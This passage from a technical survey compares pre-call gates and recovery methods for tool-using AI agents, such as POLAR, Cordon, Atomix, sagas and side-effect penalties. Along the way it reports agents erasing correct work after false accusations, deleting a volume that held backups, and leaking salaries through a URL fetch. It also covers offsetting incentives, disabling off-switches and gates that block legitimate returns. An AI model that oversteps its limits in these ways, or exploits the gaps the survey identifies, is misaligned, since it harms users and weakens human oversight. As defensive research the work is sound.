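|---|---|---|
| T1, exact inverse | Another tool undoes the effect exactly | w |
| T2, bounded reversibility | The tool can reverse its own effect while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3, compensation | A further call repairs the effect at a named kind of loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4, consumption | The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
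| T5, external side effect | The effect reaches someone outside, such as the recipient of an email | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures the curator's confidence in the annotation. The loss is also between 0 and 1 and is fixed in advance for each kind, such as a cancellation fee.

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR first rebuilds a record of the current state from the database and the calls that have already run. It does not rely on the agent's account of events. It then works backwards through the proposed calls, starting with the last, and looks up what could undo each one. It discards undo steps whose conditions fail in the current state, and annotations that a model drafted but no curator has approved. If every proposed call has an undo step left, these steps form a candidate reverse plan π, whose score is that of its weakest step:

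φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in π.

POLAR refuses if there is no complete plan or if φ(π) is below 0.80.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to a later flight. The curator has annotated the flight-change tool with T3, because the agent can change the flight back but would lose the difference in fare. With an illustrative weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, and POLAR allows the call. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76, and POLAR would refuse it.

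If the agent also proposes adding a bag, which has a reversibility score of 0.99, the minimum remains 0.855. If it adds a third call that emails the customer a travel certificate, that step scores 0 under T5, so the whole plan scores 0.

This procedure needs no language model at the moment of decision, and a person can trace the reason for each refusal to a particular annotation. It also avoids the hard search that Faber and colleagues describe, because the curator has already recorded which actions undo which. But the plan is only as reliable as those annotations, because POLAR never runs the reverse plan or simulates the state after the call. If the curator records that cancelling undoes a booking but forgets that booking also notifies a third party, POLAR will approve a call that it should refuse.

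The score is also less informative than it looks. It multiplies confidence in the repair by a loss factor, so 0.81 could describe a repair that is certain to work but carries a sizeable loss, or a doubtful repair with no loss. The loss factor depends on the kind of fee, not the amount, so fare differences of 20 and 2,000 euros produce the same score. Among 979 plans that POLAR approved, Kang and colleagues found only four distinct scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. In practice POLAR sorts calls into a few classes, much as Waghmare and Sufi do, but its boundary falls within the compensable class rather than at its edge.

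### POLAR in tests

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Six models attempted 150 runs in each of the three domains, with and without the gate. The table gives the mean task reward, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the agent completed its tasks, first without the gate and then with it:

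| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

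Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but rewards rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Some runs crashed, and when Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs, three of the four airline gains persisted, while the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank to 0.067, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The two models that did best on airline tasks without the gate, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 27B, lost reward in five of their six combinations. Refusals are less likely to help an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and more likely to hurt it. All six models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the airline gains provide little evidence of what the gate would do for a current agent.

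Blocked calls for legitimate requests plausibly explain the retail losses. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the retail reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of this agent's calls to return delivered goods and 103 to exchange them, in each case because the curator had annotated the tool with an external side effect. But customers are entitled to ask for a return, and a return is meant to have an external effect. Nobody labelled the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked across all the runs as harmful or harmless, so the rate of false blocks is unknown.

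Kang and colleagues tested the method most directly in an ablation on the airline tasks with Qwen3 8B, switching off parts of POLAR to measure what was lost. When they allowed only exact inverses (T1), POLAR had almost no inverses to use, because no airline tool exactly undoes another. Even rebooking after a cancellation creates a new reservation number. The gate then refused nearly every change, but reward still rose by 0.087. The full method raised it by 0.080 in a separate set of runs.

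The two figures are too close to rank, so there is no evidence that searching for a reverse plan helped beyond making refusals frequent. One possible explanation is that some airline customers ask for changes the agent should not grant. In those cases, a gate that blocks all changes leaves the database in the right state, regardless of why it blocks them.

Other results support the same conclusion. When Kang and colleagues varied the loss values over 58 settings, the change in reward stayed within 0.053 of the change under the original setting. A simpler gate, adapted from earlier work on registries of compensating actions, came within 0.022 of POLAR on the airline tasks with Qwen3 8B and outperformed POLAR with the two strongest models.

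POLAR can also ask the customer to confirm an action instead of refusing it. This would suit someone who has just requested a return, but the surviving records of the runs with this option are inconsistent with each other, and Kang and colleagues withheld the results.

Task reward also combines the harm a gate prevents with the work it obstructs. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measures damage directly when a user falsely accuses an agent of a mistake. Agents sometimes accept the accusation and destroy correct work to "fix" it. One countermeasure was a gate that blocked rollbacks, deletions and reversals of verified work until the agent cited independent evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time.

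In tests with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, this gate reduced the damaging corrections by about 72%, even though many agents still confessed to mistakes they had not made. The result is encouraging for the proxy, but the setting favours it, because stopping the reversal is almost always right when the accusation is false. This is less likely to hold in POLAR, where the retail customers did want to return their goods.

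### How far raters agree

Someone has to assign the reversibility classes that a gate uses, and raters often disagree. In the review of Waghmare and Sufi's registry, described earlier, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Ratings matched for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, the two ends of the scale, but for only 17 of 80 in the three classes between them.

Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as exactly restorable (R1), Sufi left one in place, moved 15 to R2 and 10 to R3, and declared five irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's gate requires approval from R2 upwards, so under the revised labels 30 of the 31 tools could no longer run without a new prompt.

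The review did not test whether independent people agree, because Sufi coauthored the registry and mostly approved an AI's suggestions. The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, where disagreement was common, although most of the registry is in R0. Weighting each class's match rate by the size of the class gives roughly 74% for the whole registry, instead of 51%.

Better instructions might settle some of the disagreements, but others depend on facts that no tool description contains. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. For example, their registry does not count incidental notifications, so a calendar edit that automatically emails the guests can still count as restorable. A reviewer who considers the guests will rate it higher. Either rating could be right, depending on who the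 guests are.

Independent raters in a study by Zhang and colleagues also had trouble judging reversibility. Pairs of trained annotators labelled recorded sequences of actions in mobile apps, and they chose the same reversibility option, out of five, only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95.0% of the time on overall impact, a three-level rating of whether they would let an agent act automatically, want to confirm first, or want to take over. Fewer options make agreement easier, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. People may find it easier to say whether they want to be asked about an action than whether anyone could undo it.

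### How often agents take irreversible actions

The more irreversible calls an agent makes, the more often a gate on them would interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common these calls are from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

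This share is much lower than the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts in R4. The registry lists each tool once, however often agents use it, whereas Anthropic counted calls, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times affects Anthropic's figure far more than one that sends a single email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo an agent's edits. An office assistant that writes to customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

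A small share of calls can also affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible calls were spread at random, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. In practice these calls surely cluster, but Anthropic could not measure how, because it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions.

The same limitation affects the labels. Claude saw the instructions and the conversation before each call, but the analysis treated every call in isolation and could not reconstruct how calls combine. Suppose an agent deletes a backup and, an hour later, the original file. Each deletion looks recoverable if the rater assumes the other copy exists, but together they destroy the data. A rater who looks at one call at a time could easily miss this, while a gate that records past calls could detect it.

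Anthropic also notes that it could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons, and that it could not tell real actions from tests, where a payment that looks irreversible may move no money. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when agents did less than they do now. The estimate suggests that, in coding-heavy use, asking before every irreversible call would rarely interrupt an agent, but it does not show that the other 99.2% of calls were safe.

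### Recoverability, severity and permission

Irreversibility is about whether a mistake can be undone, so it is a poor guide to how bad the mistake is. Under POLAR's instructions for curators, handing a customer over to a human representative counts as an external side effect and therefore scores 0, the same as using up an irreplaceable resource. Yet a handover is often the most cautious thing an agent can do.

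Recoverable actions can do serious damage before anyone undoes them. An assistant that wipes the morning's appointments from a clinic's calendar can restore every entry at noon, but the patients who were turned away have still missed their treatment. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a compensable action can cause serious harm, and they do not present their classes as a substitute for judging severity.

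Reading can do harm even though it leaves nothing to restore. An assistant that opens a colleague's medical file without permission changes no data, so both schemes put the action in their mildest class. Zhai and colleagues also list fetching a web page among the actions that leave the world unchanged, but the salaries in the earlier example leaked through such a fetch.

Some ordinary office tasks also require an irreversible action that the user has authorized. When the employee asks the assistant to pay the March invoice, the transfer to the supplier uses the same tool as a transfer to a fraudster's account would, and once the money has settled, both are equally hard to recover. A gate that checks only reversibility has to allow both or stop both.

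## Backups and compensating actions

When a call is irreversible, a gate can block it or refer it to a person. The designer can also make mistakes recoverable. Zhai and colleagues argue that only changes to the tools and the order of work, not a better model or planner, can make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. For the office assistant, this could mean copying a file before overwriting it, holding an email until the rest of the task has succeeded, or adding a tool that cancels a booking. Each change removes some actions from the unsafe set, so the gate no longer has to stop them.

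The methods come from databases, where a *transaction* is a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the term to an agent's whole task. The task *commits*, making its effects final, only if it meets its required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls the effects back or compensates for them.

### Taking a snapshot first

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a snapshot can move an edit to a private file from irreversible (R4) to exactly restorable (R1). The earlier conditions for exact restoration still apply: a full record, authority to write it back and no outside observer. The gate also needs confirmation that the snapshot exists before the call runs. The company running the agent has to declare what each snapshot covers, how to restore it and how long the company keeps it. If the snapshot fails, the gate puts the edit back in the stricter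 class. When Waghmare and Sufi made snapshots unavailable in their tests, the gate withheld the edit every time.

A snapshot can restore only the data it contains. If an agent changes an invoice, a saved copy of the original does not make a payment reversible or undo what an accounting program did after reading the new version.

Snapshots avoided almost no approval requests in Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs. Of 59 calls that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions, and a simulated restore worked for all 15. Only one of the 15 came from a harmless run, so requests in harmless runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903. These benchmarks contain few file edits, and the reduction would probably be larger for an agent that edits files all day.

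*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes snapshots a general rule for agents. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, the system copies the contents and metadata of whatever the tool call affects. The agent cannot alter this copy, and the user can restore it with a command. By default, the system keeps at most 100 snapshots, each for up to 30 days. An agent that overwrites 300 files in an afternoon could therefore cause the first 200 copies to be deleted before anybody notices a mistake.

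Fokou's principle is that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible, but Fokou acknowledges that external effects are outside that control. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email, a published message or a request to another company's service. Fokou recommends human approval for such actions. The evaluation also did not test whether restoring worked. It measured how many of 280 harmful calls the system blocked (277 under the default settings), how often it blocked harmless ones and how long it took.

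The system must also identify what to copy before it takes a snapshot. Fokou's validator checks the command that starts a script but doesn't analyse the script. If the assistant runs `cleanup.sh`, a system that makes copies only before deletions it detects may miss the ones inside the script and copy nothing.

### Delaying the commit

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running the command in a copy of the working folder, with network access blocked by default. The system lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted, then decides whether to apply those changes to the real folder. The gate can therefore inspect what a script did to these files instead of having to predict it. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to use but deleted a large number of files. Cordon discarded the deletions because they exceeded a threshold.

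Emails and other outward actions wait in an outbox until the task commits. Let T be the transaction, C the current constraints (what the user wants, what the agent is authorised to do, and the system's policy), E the outward actions, and W and D the local writes and deletions. Cordon's rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

The task may commit only if it satisfies the constraints, the system has not yet released any of its outward actions, and the system can still undo its local changes. Because the check comes at the end, it covers combinations of calls, such as reading a secret in one call and summarising it in an email three calls later.

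Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows whose risks were spread over several calls. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences prevented 14 and detected another five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were built around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is weak evidence that Cordon would prevent other harms.

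Holding back every action would make some tasks impossible, since an agent often needs the result of one call to make the next. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) therefore treats actions differently according to how recoverable they are. When its example agent books a holiday, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because it can cancel them. The confirmation email stays in a queue, and the agent receives a notice that the email is waiting. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

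Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with other methods in 500 trials where something went wrong, such as a timeout or a failed tool, and an email should not have gone out. They used a real mail server or web endpoint to record what escaped:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
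| Atomix, holding the email until commit | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of trials where the email should go out. Two other methods that delayed sending also let no unwanted emails out, so the result supports delay in general more than Atomix in particular.

Delaying an action only helps if something reveals the mistake before the commit. Atomix does not check whether an email should be sent, although a designer can add such a check. An agent also cannot delay an email if its next step depends on the reply. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the second can fail after the first has taken effect. For example, the assistant might pay the supplier and then find that the mail server is down. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software layered on top of the tools can rule this out, because the tools themselves would have to support a joint commit.

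### Registering a compensating action

If an action has to take effect immediately, the designer can prepare a repair in advance. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced a pattern for this in 1987, the *saga*, which Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply to language-model agents. A saga splits a long task into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

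Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

In Chang and Geng's example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and pays any fees. To make this possible, SagaLLM stores the confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the model's conversation, so they remain available even if they drop out of the model's context. The tests used planning problems, such as rescheduling a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, where compensation meant revising a timetable. The results therefore don't show how well the method repairs real bookings.

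Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain that compensation reverses the meaning of an action but does not have to restore the earlier state. Suppose a customer returns some goods. The purchase may already have caused the shop to reorder stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets cash or store credit, whether the shop cancels the reorder, and whether the customer stays on the list. Somebody has to make these choices when registering the compensating action.

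Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to complete once it has begun. A database can enforce this for its own records, but an agent's cancellation may fail or arrive after the deadline. Atomix then reports the leftover effect to its operator. The requirement is hardest to meet when the repair depends on someone else. For example, an office assistant could register "ask for a refund" as the compensation for a transfer, but a fraudster who received the transfer will not return the money.

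### Undoing a mistake without losing later work

Restoring a snapshot can erase a colleague's later work, as noted earlier. In the notation of the previous section, the agent's action a turns state s into a[s], and the colleague's legitimate work w then turns that into w[a[s]]. The snapshot brings back s, but the colleague would want

w[s],

the state that would exist if the agent had never acted and the colleague had done the same work. Korth and colleagues use a comparison of this kind as a central criterion for compensation, although they also allow weaker forms.

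Waghmare and Sufi tested how often simple undo methods achieve this. An agent edited a text file, and in some scenarios another edit followed. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. One restored the whole file from a snapshot, and another did so only if nobody had changed the file since. The last was a *three-way merge*, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's changes. They repeated each combination on four versions of the file, which differed in character set and line endings. All four gave the same result:

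| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit erased | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

The merge stops when both edits affect the same line because it cannot determine what the colleague would have written there without the agent's text. Leaving the file alone preserves the colleague's work but also leaves the agent's mistake in place.

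Databases had the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and inserted a row as a later user would. They then undid the creation by dropping the table, which returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the row. A check that only compared the database with its starting state would have reported a perfect recovery.

A more selective undo worked better. After an agent changed a value in one row, the researchers restored the old value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This preserved a later edit to another row and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

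In Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, an undo that moves a project back by one commit (a saved set of changes) can remove the wrong person's commit. When a colleague had committed something after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's there, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A guard prevented this by blocking the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest.

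These Git and SQLite tests covered 16 scenarios with two sample texts each, and repeating them all gave identical results. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe particular claims, so the tests do not show how often undo fails in practice. In every test, the later edits finished before the undo began. An edit that arrives between the check and the restore would recreate the timing problem described earlier.

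Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* describes a more ambitious system, built for an email server. It records what users do, and after an operator repairs the server, it replays those actions on the repaired version. This computes w[s] directly. Replaying can produce results that differ from what users have already seen, so the system tracks these inconsistencies and compensates for them. The prototype could store days or weeks of actions on a single disk with little loss of speed.

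### Undo commands that restore only part of the state

An undo can fail even when nobody else has changed anything. Waghmare and Sufi's registry listed the Git commit tool as exactly restorable and documented a command to reverse it. For an ordinary commit, the command restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files and history but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. They did not establish that every other way of undoing the commit would fail, but the documented command needed a condition for exact restoration that the registry had omitted.

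Chen and colleagues found larger gaps when they used Git as a general backup. In 15 trials, they scripted five kinds of failed agent step, undid each one, and checked whether work could resume. Git's restore and reset commands each left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git does not track new files until someone adds them, and work could not resume in any trial. When they added a command that deletes untracked files, work could resume in 12 trials. The other three failed because Git had not restored changed file permissions. Cordon left no differences, and work resumed in all 15 trials. However, to save time, its sandbox snapshots leave out some folders that change often, including the one where Git keeps its merge markers.

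Closing a browser tab seems harmless until the tab contains an unfinished draft. Waghmare and Sufi wrote drafts in five kinds of editor, closed the tab, and tried to get the text back:

| Editor | Reopen closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopen closed tab in Safari | Open the address again in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text field, never saved | Full draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text field, saved for the tab's session only | Full draft | Nothing | Nothing |
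| Text field, saved locally after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text field, saved only after the first edit | Full draft | First edit only | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, never saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The browsers ran under different kinds of automation, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. In Chromium and Firefox, restarting the whole browser also lost the unsaved text in the field, even with the same user profile.

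### Reversibility in a particular environment

No single rating for "close tab" fits all of these results. The registry rates it as hard to recover, which is too strict for an editor that saves every change and too lenient if the only copy of a draft disappears. Irreversibility therefore depends on both the action and the environment, and a tool's name gives at most a default rating. Besides the inputs already listed for this proxy, a gate needs evidence that the recovery method works in that environment.

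Taking backups into account makes the proxy more useful, because a company with good backups can allow calls that would otherwise need approval. It also makes the proxy depend on information about backups that may be wrong. If the gate wrongly treats a backup as missing, it requests approval unnecessarily or makes a false block. If it wrongly treats one as available, it allows a destructive call, which is a miss.

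Mohammadi and colleagues measured this kind of error by giving the email tool the wrong class, so that Atomix no longer held back its messages. The number of emails wrongly sent rose from 0 to 300 out of 500. Mistaken beliefs about backups cause the same kind of failure. A backup may exist when the gate checks for it and still be useless afterwards. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted a volume that also held the backups.

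A gate should treat an unconfirmed backup as missing, and the company should keep its copies where the agent's credentials cannot reach them. Even a confirmed copy may not be restorable. Operators can check by regularly restoring a copy to a test system and comparing the result with the original, including permissions and any other state that the agent's tools can change.

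## External side effects

Restoring a backup does not undo external side effects, so designers also check whether a tool call crosses the trust boundary. The term "side effect" has an older and broader meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to any disruption that the task did not require. Researchers in that field tried to measure such disruption without listing everything that might go wrong.

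### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast two tasks. An agent that has to cross a room may break a vase on the way, while an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would also forbid the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step, which leaves

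r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₁′).

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s₁ is the state that results, and s₁′ is a *baseline* state. The function d measures how far s₁ departs from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking a vase exceeds the reward for saving a second, but the penalty for breaking eggs is smaller than the reward for making an omelette.

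Their choice for d is *relative reachability*, the average loss of options. Let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 (never) to 1. If S is the set of all states, then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all x in S.

Suppose a folder holds two files, a and b, and the agent can only delete them. The four possible states are {a, b}, {a}, {b} and the empty folder {}. Let R be 1 if the agent can reach a state at all and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline be the untouched folder:

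| State after the agent acts | States still reachable | Options lost | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | All four | None | 0 |
| {b} | {b}, {} | {a, b}, {a} | 2/4 |
| {} | {} | {a, b}, {a}, {b} | 3/4 |

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It would give the maximum penalty for deleting one file, so deleting b after a would add no penalty. Relative reachability penalizes the second deletion too. If the agent also had a tool that restored deleted files, every state would remain reachable and d would stay at 0.

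Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost goals where Krakovna and colleagues measure lost states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and computes how much an action changes its ability to score on each. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward, with later reward discounted, that the agent could collect under function i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty, before scaling, is

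Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the extra functions.

Taking the absolute value counts gains as well as losses. Gains matter because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The functions can be random. Five were enough in small grid worlds, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that agents avoided many side effects in much larger worlds with only one.

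### Baselines and offsetting

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, which is the simplest choice, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. If a colleague deletes file a for her own reasons, the agent's penalty rises to 2/4, so it has an incentive to stop her. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in an environment where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent penalized using relative reachability took the dish off the belt.

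Comparing the actual state with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another, called *offsetting*. In a second test, the agent received a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. An office assistant with the same incentive might rescue a file from an automatic clean-up and then delete it. The versions that avoided offsetting penalized only lost options and ignored how long it would take to reach a state, so the agent incurred no penalty for rescuing the vase and had nothing to offset.

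Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized once for each action, and undoing the action later doesn't cancel the penalty. This *stepwise inaction* baseline passed both of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it. But some effects are delayed. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, so the comparison has to project what would follow from acting and from doing nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, notes that the projection must extend far enough to include the delayed effects.

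Preventing all offsetting also prevents the useful kind. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and must close it to keep the wind from knocking over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline prevented harmful offsetting while allowing useful offsetting.

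### Why a gate cannot compute these measures

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed relative reachability for a language-model agent. The nearest attempt comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but change what goes into it. Several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each proposed action and a declared safe action a₀. The penalty is

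Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system raises the weight of this penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one, so that the rate of harm settles near a chosen target.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming tasks. Each task had three candidate patches, and in about half of the tasks the most thorough patch contained a planted vulnerability. The least thorough patch served as a₀. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a vulnerable patch in 5.0% of tasks and solved 14.3% of tasks. Always choosing a₀ solved 12.0%, while ignoring the overseers solved 29.0% but accepted a vulnerable patch in 55.0%.

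A gate could compute these scores before a call runs. But they measure how differently the overseers rate two actions, which may have little to do with which states remain reachable after either action. The method also needs a safe alternative for every decision and a way to find out afterwards whether the chosen action did harm.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses recorded runs to estimate a related quantity, the agent's ability to influence its surroundings. A drop in that ability would be a poor measure of side effects because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, an agent could destroy something of value by swapping the sushi for a vase while its overall influence stayed the same.

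The original measures are impractical for tool-using agents because of the inputs they require. Relative reachability requires a transition model, which specifies where each action can lead from each state. If the assistant is about to email the supplier that the March invoice has been paid, the model would have to include whatever the supplier might do after reading the message. The measure also requires the reachability between every pair of states, and a model with a billion states has 10^18 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact form is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world.

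The baseline requires a second prediction, of what would happen if the assistant did not send the email. The employee might send it an hour later, or the supplier might phone. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator of their grid worlds, but no such simulator exists for an office. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) takes the baseline as given and acknowledges that the right choice of baseline may not be obvious.

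Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway. Similarly, an assistant that stops halfway through replacing a company's passwords might lock everyone out. Lindner and colleagues also note that when small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, almost everything the agent does will look like a big departure from inaction. A penalty on such departures will then either stop the agent from acting or be too weak to prevent harm. Office work is probably somewhat like this, since even a routine email can change what its reader does that day.

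### Declaring a boundary instead

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) says that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at evaluation time. A gate has to decide before the call, so it uses a much simpler check. It flags the call if the call will reach any person or system that the designer has not declared to be inside the trust boundary.

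For `send_email(to, body)`, this takes one lookup per recipient and doesn't require predicting what anyone will do. The hard parts are choosing B and working out D for tools that reach people not named in their arguments.

The crudest way to flag external side effects is to flag the whole tool. The Model Context Protocol's open-world hint works this way, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sending an email as an example. The hint has the same value whether the email goes to a colleague or a competitor. The Model Context Protocol group that works on hints has not yet decided whether they should be able to change between calls.

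*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no hints, compared with 41.5% in an earlier, hand-picked sample. Servers tended to annotate either all of their tools (72 servers) or none (122 servers).

The hint covers incoming as well as outgoing information. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, the most common combination of hints described a read-only, open-world tool that is safe to call repeatedly. It accounted for 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% once they excluded the one dominant publisher. A gate that required confirmation for every open-world call would keep interrupting an agent that was looking things up.

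Some designers write their own catalogues of effects. POLAR's catalogue includes a class for tools that affect outsiders, which effectively marks them as *sinks*, places where data or effects leave the system. Kovalenko and Redchych use four labels: pure, read, write and destructive. They label sending an email as destructive because the recipient can't unread it, even though sending only adds a message to the mailbox. Deletions and payments get the same label, so the label doesn't show whether a call reaches anyone outside the system.

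*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to submit a plan that labels the side effects of each step as file, database, network or compute. One of its nine rules covers network access. These labels classify a call by its channel, which is only loosely related to whom the call reaches. A request to the company's own server uses the network, while saving a file in a folder that a client can open may look like an ordinary file operation.

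Lists of approved recipients, web domains and code repositories come closest to defining B directly. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, has a configurable boundary of this kind. The entries need to be specific because anyone can open an account on a public code-hosting site, so approving the whole domain would approve an attacker's repository along with the company's.

The list of approved destinations also affects how often the gate interrupts. Waghmare and Sufi left it empty when they replayed recorded runs through their guard, so every destination counted as outside. A company that listed its own addresses would probably see fewer approval requests than they did.

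### Calls that are hard to place

Some calls change only internal data but cause another system to contact outsiders. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock. The call changes one field in the company's calendar, and the calendar then emails every guest, including partners at other firms. These emails are *incidental notifications*, messages that a system sends as a by-product of a change.

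Researchers differ on how to treat the notifications sent when an agent moves a calendar event. Kovalenko and Redchych label moving an event as an ordinary write that someone can correct later. Waghmare and Sufi's registry also leaves the notification out. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, is stricter. If an agent moves a meeting and sends outside partners reschedule invitations that the user did not request, the benchmark counts them as an unauthorised action.

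Ignoring the notification is reasonable when it contains only the new time, which the guests need to know. But if the assistant has also rewritten the event's description, the notification may send that text to outsiders, as an email would. A gate can read the guest list first and treat the edit as an email to everyone on it. Turning notifications off would keep the edit inside the boundary, but the guests might then arrive at the old time.

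A web request can carry information out in its address, as in the salary leak. A developer can honestly mark `fetch_url` as both read-only and open-world, so a gate that exempts read-only tools would let the leak through.

Flagging every request would catch the leak, but it would also flag every ordinary search. A gate could exempt trusted domains. It could also exempt addresses that the user typed, since the agent could not have added the salaries to them. For addresses that the agent composed, the gate would need to track protected data from its source to the recipient, which is what the exfiltration proxy is meant to do.

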